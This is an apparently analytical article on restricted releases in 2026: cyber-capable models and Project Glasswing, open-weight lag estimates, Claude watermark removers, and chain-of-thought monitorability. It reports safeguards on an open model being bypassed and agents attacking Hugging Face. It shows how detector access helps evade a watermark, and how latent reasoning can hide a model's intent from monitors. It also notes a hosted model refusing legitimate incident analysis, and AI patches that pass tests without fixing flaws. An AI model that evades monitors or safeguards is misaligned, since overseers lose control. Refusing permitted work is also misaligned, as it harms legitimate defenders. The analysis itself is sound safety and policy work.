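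GPT-2 was a weak model. OpenAI estimated that it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical ones. Clark writes that all the misuses OpenAI predicted eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining attackers as skilled and well funded as themselves. In practice, disruptive uses spread once there were simple interfaces that anyone could use.

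The lack of visible misuse is therefore weak evidence that staging prevented any. The case for staging is stronger if its purpose was partly to rehearse for more dangerous models. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was also symbolic, because publication habits had to change before models became more dangerous. Several companies did change theirs, at least for a while, and later publication guidelines drew on the episode. But most outside researchers, including those who might have found defences, had to wait for the larger versions along with everyone else. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

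### From downloads to hosted services

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger successor. The company kept the weights private and sold access through a hosted service, so it could watch for misuse, which it could not do with GPT-2. GPT-3 also cost at least ten times as much to train, more than most students could afford even with a sponsor. But outside researchers could study the model only as far as the service allowed.

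In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper says that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. A maker who wants to study a tool's effect on watermarks or detectors during the hosted stage therefore has to keep the weights secure for at least that long.

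## How much time did restricted release buy in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown security flaws and write exploits for them without human help, but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic could demonstrate the model's dangerous ability, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 seven years earlier because of misuse it could only predict.

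Anthropic expected other companies to build models with the same capabilities soon, and wanted the organisations behind important software to fix its flaws first. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model and how much defenders fixed in the meantime.

### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. In May, Anthropic said in a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended access from the initial group of about 50 partners to include about 150 more. By October it had merged Glasswing and a scheme for vetted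 security professionals into three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the common belief that the model was better than others at finding flaws. Axios noted in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the model.

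The evidence is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at writing them than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April. Early comparisons did not show this gap because both models scored near the maximum. On ExploitBench, a harder test with 41 known flaws, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program in 21 cases. Anthropic reports that no other model did so under the same conditions. Anthropic was therefore mainly withholding the ability to turn a flaw into an attack, the step that stops most unskilled attackers.

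The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that a second model, GPT-5.5, had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still watch for misuse and ban users.

### How far behind were open models in July?

Nobody can ban people from using an open-weight model, so the first one with skills comparable to the restricted models' would make the restriction permanently ineffective. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how close open-weight models were to that level.

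AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding flaws and exploiting them. Eighteen tasks were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 required one to three years of it, 19 required three to ten, and eight required more than ten. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates.

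In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The whole attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | On the 70 tasks | On the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
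| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were both cheap, however. GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with about $15 for Opus 4.6, on tasks that both always solved.

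The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

A lag calculated this way depends on the choice of test. In the spring, Dualuse, whose researchers look for flaws in real systems, had already seen GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws from Dualuse's past work. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It trusted its simulated networks less than its short tasks because it had fewer networks and nobody was defending them. The short tasks could make the lag look too small if most of them were easy for both models. This is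 less likely because GLM-5.2 kept pace at all four levels of difficulty, but the top level had only eight tasks.

For Glasswing, the most important limit of AISI's comparison was that it had matched the open models with closed ones from before April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A joint US and UK test that month suggested they had not done so yet. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Kimi K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 cases, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

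### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and presented the release as a benefit to defenders. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

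A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, welcomed the delay. The researcher knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and part of the danger was a side effect of that training. On CyberGym, which tests flaw-finding, the model scored 84.5 percent, slightly above the 83.8 percent Z.ai reported for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model at the time. But its score for writing exploits also more than doubled, from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Mythos 5 was still well ahead at writing exploits, with 78.0 percent, as Baptista and Chen reported for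 Reuters.

Two weeks was very little time for repairs. According to Anthropic, patching one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes that long on average. A partner who found such a flaw with GLM-5.3 on the first day might just have had a patch ready when the weights came out, but most users would not have installed it.

The safeguards did not hold up well either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Longer testing might have produced better safeguards, but people who have a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing.

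### Was the head start about five months?

If the weights came out on schedule in late August, attackers had to wait just under five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Z.ai's delay accounted for about a tenth of that time.

This assumes that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working exploits in 410 attempts with GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview, so by their count Mythos Preview's advantage had almost gone. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous supports Anthropic's case for restricting access. But the count is awkward for Anthropic too, because it makes a model that anyone can download look nearly as capable as one Anthropic had refused to sell.

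The available outside tests support a more limited conclusion. On 17 September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for security work. In October the security research firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Z.ai's lower exploit score doesn't contradict Anthropic's count, because Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. An open model could have caught up with the best closed model of April and still trailed the best one of August.

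Not all five months were due to Glasswing, because open-model developers would have needed time to catch up even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview as a hosted service from the start. The restriction mainly stopped attackers from using Mythos Preview through an ordinary account. How much that mattered depends on how well Anthropic could have spotted and banned those attackers, and Anthropic had said in May that its safeguards were not good enough.

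The restriction may also have slowed imitators. A developer can train a model on a better model's answers, a practice known as distillation, but this requires access to the better model. Dualuse mentions an allegation that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6. If that is true, keeping Mythos Preview from the public could have delayed imitators by some extra weeks or months, though nobody has measured how many.

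### What did defenders repair?

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

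Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover a separate project, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, mistakenly counted the open-source reports as part of the 10,000 and concluded that people had patched less than one percent of everything found.

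The open-source figures are still low. Anthropic publishes both a running total of patches and a ledger of individual flaws, and the two disagree.

| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's total | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | No comparable count |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,600 | 421 | 202 |
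| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued from the ledger that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. But Anthropic's total of known patches rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so it is a poor measure of how fast people were fixing the findings.

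Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by November, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of its findings. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that its 90-day deadline had barely begun to run, but that explanation was weaker by November.

There is also little evidence of what would have happened without the repairs. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. Schneier complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its results without releasing the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but it makes Glasswing's benefits hard for outsiders to check.

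### Why finding outran fixing

Mythos Preview could search thousands of files without supervision, but most of the later steps needed people. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report before the maintainer could design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found.

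Skipping the review would not have been safe. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were both real and serious. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a common program for transferring data, received five supposed vulnerabilities and confirmed one.

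Anthropic later offered projects a scanning service that left more of this checking to maintainers. Curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from the service, according to VulnCheck. The service may help a project with time to spare, but for a busy one it only shifts the backlog of unchecked reports to the maintainers.

Waiting also made some findings useless. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic told them, and by November the company had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. These are a small share of the total, but they suggest other people found some of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited for review.

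AI models were not reliable enough to write the patches unsupervised. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of information they gave the models. Neither model often produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. Some patches passed the available tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The six flaws were unusually complex, so the models may do better on routine ones, but an engineer would still have to work out which patches to trust.

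Companies repairing their own code fixed flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies not having to report each flaw to volunteers and wait for a fix. So for much of the repair work, having a maintainer with enough time mattered more than having the best model.

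### Did the restriction achieve anything?

In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that few serious attacks had been tied to the open model, GLM-5.3. This counts against the more alarming predictions. In August, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned that models of this kind would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If attackers made little use of GLM-5.3, keeping a similar model from them for five months may not have prevented much.

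But the weights had been public for only a month or two, and attacks with an open model are hard to trace. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers this privacy a large part of open models' appeal to criminals, who could use them at many stages of an attack. Victims who notice a break-in usually can't tell which model was used. Lambert's observation is therefore better evidence against an immediate wave of obvious attacks than against a gradual increase.

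Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness helps defenders more. His example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* is from July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked a hosted commercial model to analyse its records of the attack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so it did not have to send passwords and other sensitive data to anyone.

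The case shows that a restriction can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, and that defenders may need a tool at short notice. Approving security teams in advance would have prevented the refusal, but not the need to send the data elsewhere. The case is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview, because Hugging Face needed help reading records, and a model months behind the best closed ones was good enough for that.

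In a June Lawfare article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos on their desk. He calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and would rather governments improve the security of their own and private systems. He also doubts that safeguards on closed models achieve much, citing a hacker with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

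Uren was right that open models would soon catch up, and GLM-5.3 arrived within about two months of his article. But a temporary restriction may still be useful if it gives governments and companies time to secure their systems, as Glasswing tried to do. Mozilla's 271 repairs would have been less useful if every attacker could have searched the same code with the same model on the same day. Uren's argument is much stronger for software that nobody was repairing. For an open-source project that received its first report in October, the only benefit of the five months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared was that attackers without a comparable model were less likely to find the flaw first.

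### What would a delay do for a watermark?

The developer of a new translation program that defeats a text watermark could follow Anthropic's example and share it first with people who can respond. If the company that holds the watermark's key also runs the language model, it can strengthen the watermark itself, much as Mozilla repaired Firefox. A few weeks might be enough, and the developer could ask about progress before extending the delay.

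A small team that maintains a free deepfake detector is more like the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It may need examples, computing power and someone to retrain the detector, and a longer delay would change little without them. When nobody can repair a tool, as with an abandoned detector, a delay is useful only for the few days it takes to warn the people who rely on it.

The four to seven months that AISI measured are also a poor guide to how long such a delay could last, because AISI was measuring how quickly well-funded developers caught up with some of the most capable models. A competitor might copy a photo filter or a file converter in a few days, before even a well-staffed company had finished testing its detector.

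## What happened when watermark removers were published?

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced in a help article that new Claude models would watermark their text, which SiliconANGLE covered the next day in *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Anthropic wanted to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it applied the watermark worldwide and gave customers no way to turn it off. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, took the use of a help page instead of a product announcement as a sign that the watermark was a compliance measure, not a new feature. Within days, several developers published tools to remove the watermark.

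### A remover in five hours

Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, published the most popular tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. He built the first version in about five hours, according to *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* later reported more than 15,000. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60 percent in a week.

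Meyer told Business Insider that he was "all for content attribution" and objected only to the technique, because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". A text would carry the same mark whether Claude wrote it or only helped to edit it. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) reports that other users shared this worry, including some fiction writers who feared that a misleading mark could wreck their reputations. Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Business Insider spoke to four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend, according to *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (Subscription Insider, 2026).

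Anthropic answered the critics on 14 August. It said that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the changes may be too few for a detector to register. The watermark holds no information about the user, and Anthropic's tests had found no effect on the quality of the text. The company was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

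This deals with only part of Meyer's complaint. His objection is weak for proofreading, but a heavy edit or a translation still gets the same mark as a text that Claude wrote from nothing. Edwards, who writes on internet law, defends that result because the mark is meant to alert readers that AI may have been involved, and it would be nearly useless if companies could apply it only to text that AI wrote entirely. Edwards thinks the fault lies with people who treat the mark as proof of authorship. That may be right, but it doesn't help a novelist whose publisher makes that mistake. Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects the burden to fall mainly on people who use AI properly, and thinks Anthropic marked more than the law seems to require.

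Edwards writes that Meyer favours signed labels in a file's metadata instead of watermarks, but these labels disappear when someone copies the text into an email. Meyer's tool also removed metadata, so it went further than his objection to the watermark required.

### Why nobody could tell whether the removers worked

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released in 2025, put a visible logo on every video, and about half a dozen websites soon offered to remove it. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three of them, and all three worked. Anyone could confirm this by looking at the video, but confirming that a hidden pattern is gone from a text requires a detector, and in mid-August Anthropic had not yet released its detector.

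SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described the removers' claims as unverified. Many of the tools handled only metadata or hidden characters, which are easier to remove, and Claude's watermark contains no hidden characters. Meyer admitted then that his tool could not yet remove the pattern in the wording. Less than a week later, the tool tried to remove it, but success was not guaranteed.

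There may have been no watermarked text to test the tools on. Some reports, including Stanciuc's, dated the watermark to 2 August, when the EU rules took effect. But on 14 August Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models", and it planned to add the watermark to older models over the coming months. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* identifies Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, as the first new Claude models with the watermark. So Meyer's project probably collected its first 14,000 stars, and some customers probably cancelled, before Claude produced any watermarked text for the public.

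An untested remover can still do harm. SC Media warned of a supply-chain risk, in which malicious code could reach people through software they chose to install. Someone who trusts a remover that fails may unknowingly send out watermarked text. Edwards also expects lawyers to cite removers to cast doubt on watermarks as evidence, and that argument can succeed even if no remover works. A remover cannot explain why a watermark is present, so logically the doubt should apply only to a missing watermark, which was already weak evidence.

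### Should everyone have the detector?

With a public detector, anyone could have tested Meyer's tool on the day Claude began to watermark its text. Readers and editors could also check suspicious passages themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says the detector makes the EU's marking obligation meaningful, since a mark is of little use to people who can't look for it. A public detector would also be fairer. Without one, if a newspaper with access finds a watermark in a freelancer's article, the freelancer has no way to repeat the test.

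The difficulty is that a person trying to evade the watermark could use the same detector to check each attempt. Suppose that a rewriting program gets a text past the detector one time in five, and that each attempt is independent. Without access to the detector, the evader has to publish one version and hope, with a 20 percent chance of success. With access, the evader can check ten versions and publish one that passes. The chance that at least one will pass is

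1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. The detector has not become any less accurate, but it now catches far fewer of the people who are trying hardest to avoid it.

Limiting the number of checks helps somewhat, and Edwards notes that the EU's code of practice encourages companies to do so. With three checks instead of ten, an evader's chance of success falls to 49 percent. But evaders can come back the next day or open several accounts, and a limit tight enough to stop them would also inconvenience a teacher with thirty essays to check.

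Anthropic offered the detector only to selected groups when Fable 5.1 came out, and still did so in early December, although it said it planned to expand access over time. Its public checking page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads only the signed labels attached to files.

Even with the restriction, users could learn whether removers work as claimed. A researcher with access to the detector could run the popular tools on watermarked text and publish how often each one fails. Evaders would still be unable to check their own texts. If one remover worked well, however, naming it in the study would advertise it.

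### How Google opened its detector

Google faced the same choice earlier and opened its detector in steps. In May 2025 it gave the first testers access to a website that checks for its SynthID watermarks, and it invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content* reports that this early version also checked text. Google later let everyone check images in its Gemini app. By then it had watermarked over 20 billion pieces of content, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The website opened to the public in October 2026.

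Evaders could check their work before the website's long test period ended. Once Gemini could check images, anyone could alter a picture made with Google's AI and ask Gemini whether the watermark was still there. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, noted before the website opened that internet users had already made tools that claimed to remove SynthID watermarks. In the last months of the test, restricting access to the website mainly withheld some conveniences. The website covers several companies' watermarks and was designed to highlight the marked parts of an image or video, whereas Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's checker only OpenAI's.

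Journalists did get time to try the website and give Google feedback, a smaller benefit than stopping evasion but easier to establish. Simons reports that even the public version requires users to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative offered no alternative. This shuts out people who don't want such an account, though it probably also helps Google notice someone who checks hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture.

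Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* does not list text among the things the public website checks. Google and Anthropic therefore both let anyone check some kinds of file, but not text. This may be because, as Edwards points out, removing a watermark from an image or video tends to leave traces, whereas people constantly edit and reformat text for legitimate reasons. A public detector would probably help an evader more with text than with images.

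### Cheap removal tools in China

Chinese social media platforms unintentionally give every user a rough detector. If a platform recognises an uploaded picture as AI-generated, it adds a public notice, so a person who wants to avoid the notice can upload the picture and see whether one appears.

In *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, 尹 (2026) reports that journalists from the Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, tested watermark removers in June 2026. They used AI to make pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms without declaring their origin. Every platform added an AI notice within ten minutes. The journalists then bought two removal tools on a second-hand marketplace, where most such tools cost between 1 and 10 yuan (roughly 14 cents to $1.40), and subscribed to an app for 19.8 yuan a month. When they processed the pictures and reposted them, the notices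 no longer appeared, even on a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" mark.

The invented jewellery shop gained a few followers within days. One person asked how to buy the earrings, and another proposed working together. Nobody paid for anything, but the test showed that removing the notice could mislead real customers.

The experts the newspaper consulted were not impressed by the tools. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called them a low-level form of attack and said that a true hidden watermark would survive. Another expert said that China's labelling standard includes an optional security field that would let platforms detect tampering with a label.

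The experts think the platforms missed the pictures because their first check relies mainly on metadata labels. Fully examining every upload would take a lot of computing power and slow down posting, which annoys users. The platforms' detection models may also lag behind new versions of the tools. If this is right, the tools succeeded because the platforms weren't willing to check uploads more thoroughly, and a stronger watermark would change little until the platforms checked for it.

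The test was small, and the newspaper did not compare the paid tools with ordinary software. Since a screenshot can also remove a metadata label, some buyers may have paid for something they could have done for free. The removal of the visible mark is better evidence that the tools did more than a screenshot can.

### What could withholding a remover achieve?

Even if every tool built to remove watermarks, such as Meyer's, had been withheld, watermarks could still have been lost in other ways. A translation program or writing assistant may remove one as a side effect. Claude's watermark can also fail inside Anthropic's own products. By early December, 19 Claude models carried it, but according to Anthropic, six of the older ones might not do so reliably if a customer changed certain ordinary settings.

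How much withholding removers could achieve depends on what their users would do instead. Suppose Claude writes a million watermarked texts, people use 20,000 of them to deceive someone, and the detector recognises every text whose watermark survives. Suppose also that ordinary translation and rewriting remove the watermark from 200,000 honest texts, and purpose-built removers remove it from 8,000 deceptive ones.

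| | Share of all texts recognised | Share of deceptive texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Removers are available | 79.2% | 60% |
| No removers, and half of their users switch to ordinary software | 79.6% | 80% |
| No removers, and all of their users switch to ordinary software | 79.2% | 60% |

Removers would barely affect a platform's estimate of how much AI text it carries. They might matter a lot to a fact-checker, but only if many deceivers would give up without a special tool. Edwards believes that most people who are neither criminals nor technically minded won't bother with obscure apps, so the watermark will probably keep working in everyday use. Those people also have little reason to deceive. A determined deceiver can paste text into a translation program instead, which is about as easy as using a remover and possibly easier than installing one from GitHub.

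Withholding Meyer's remover would not have gained much time either. It was a five-hour project that many programmers could have done, and several published removers in the same week, so people looking for one would have found another. Withholding his might have reduced publicity for the idea, though the watermark's announcement had already prompted people to search for removers.

The case for publishing the removers is not strong either. When nobody can repair a mechanism, a release can do good by warning people not to rely on it. But Anthropic had already said that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and the removers added nothing to that warning because nobody could measure whether they worked. They mainly benefited people with an honest reason to avoid a misleading mark, who had to trust that the mark was gone.

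Anthropic suggests that it is arguable whether text is still AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. This is reasonable if a person does the rewriting. If another AI program does it, a machine still wrote the text, but no watermark remains for Claude's detector to find. Whether the reader is worse off depends on whether that program adds its own watermark and whether anyone can check for it.

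Removers may also unintentionally help investigators. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of one as "quite a smoking gun", since it suggests that the user wanted to hide something. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a novelist might use a remover for the reason Meyer gives. But running a text through a translation program doesn't suggest an intent to hide anything, so a deceiver who did that because no remover was available would leave less evidence of intent.

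## Should research that makes AI reasoning harder to read be published?

Researchers who change how an AI model reasons usually want a cheaper or more capable model, whereas the developers who published watermark removers intended to defeat a watermark. Even so, some of the researchers' designs leave less of the reasoning readable to monitors.

Many models now write a chain of thought, a working text in ordinary language, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text. Models often write plainly that they are about to cheat on a task or obey a malicious instruction from a website. The text also helps after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said it was one of the only ways to work out what OpenAI's agents had done when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra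 model*).

### Why the reasoning is readable

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, each doing some calculation, to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Within a pass, results move up the stack but not back down, so if a problem needs more steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this written reasoning, the chain of thought, as the model's working memory.

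People can usually understand a model's chain of thought because models learn to write from human language. Developers also try to reward only the final answer, so a model has no direct incentive in training to make its reasoning look innocent. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

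### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Writing out their reasoning slows AI models down. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that models spend computing power on words such as "the" and "is" that don't bring them closer to an answer. A model passes long lists of numbers between its layers, and each list can hold far more information than one word. Researchers call reasoning in these numbers latent reasoning.

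Researchers at Meta published a design in 2024 in which the model feeds its internal numbers back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) explains that this step both improves efficiency and removes the readable record. A looped transformer instead runs each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. In both designs the loss of oversight is a side effect, but a developer can't simply restore the text and keep the efficiency gain.

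Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much reasoning a design can hide. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without passing through something readable. In an ordinary transformer it is proportional to the number of layers, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains. Counted in layers, the depth of a model with L layers, b of which run r times, is roughly

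L + b(r − 1)

A little looping resembles adding layers, which developers do anyway. A model with 40 layers that runs eight of them four times has a depth of 64. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that larger models can also do more before they write anything. But if the same 40-layer model runs those eight layers 64 times, its depth is 544. In Meta's design, a 40-layer model that feeds its numbers back into itself 100 times before writing a word has a depth of about 4,040.

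### What the 2025 position paper asked for

In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other institutions argued that reading models' reasoning was a valuable addition to other safety measures, and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it.

The researchers thought the written reasoning was an incomplete record. A model may write down harmless reasoning and leave out the rest, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning, so they warned that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. They also named threats besides latent reasoning. With much more training on final answers alone, the text might drift away from ordinary language. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.

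The paper asks developers to build tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. It also asks them to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to consider those results when deciding what to train or deploy. For example, a company that deploys a new architecture without readable reasoning would explain that choice in the system card.

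Korbak and colleagues wanted more research on which architectures weaken monitoring and on whether hybrid designs could keep some of the reasoning visible. They did not ask anyone to withhold a method.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Developers and researchers soon began building the tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presented a way to check, with few resources, whether a model's reasoning is legible and covers the steps behind its answer. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in an issue brief that developers report such results. OpenAI published much of its test suite and added results for older models to those models' system cards.

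Early results were reassuring. One OpenAI test measures whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this probably can't keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning either. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

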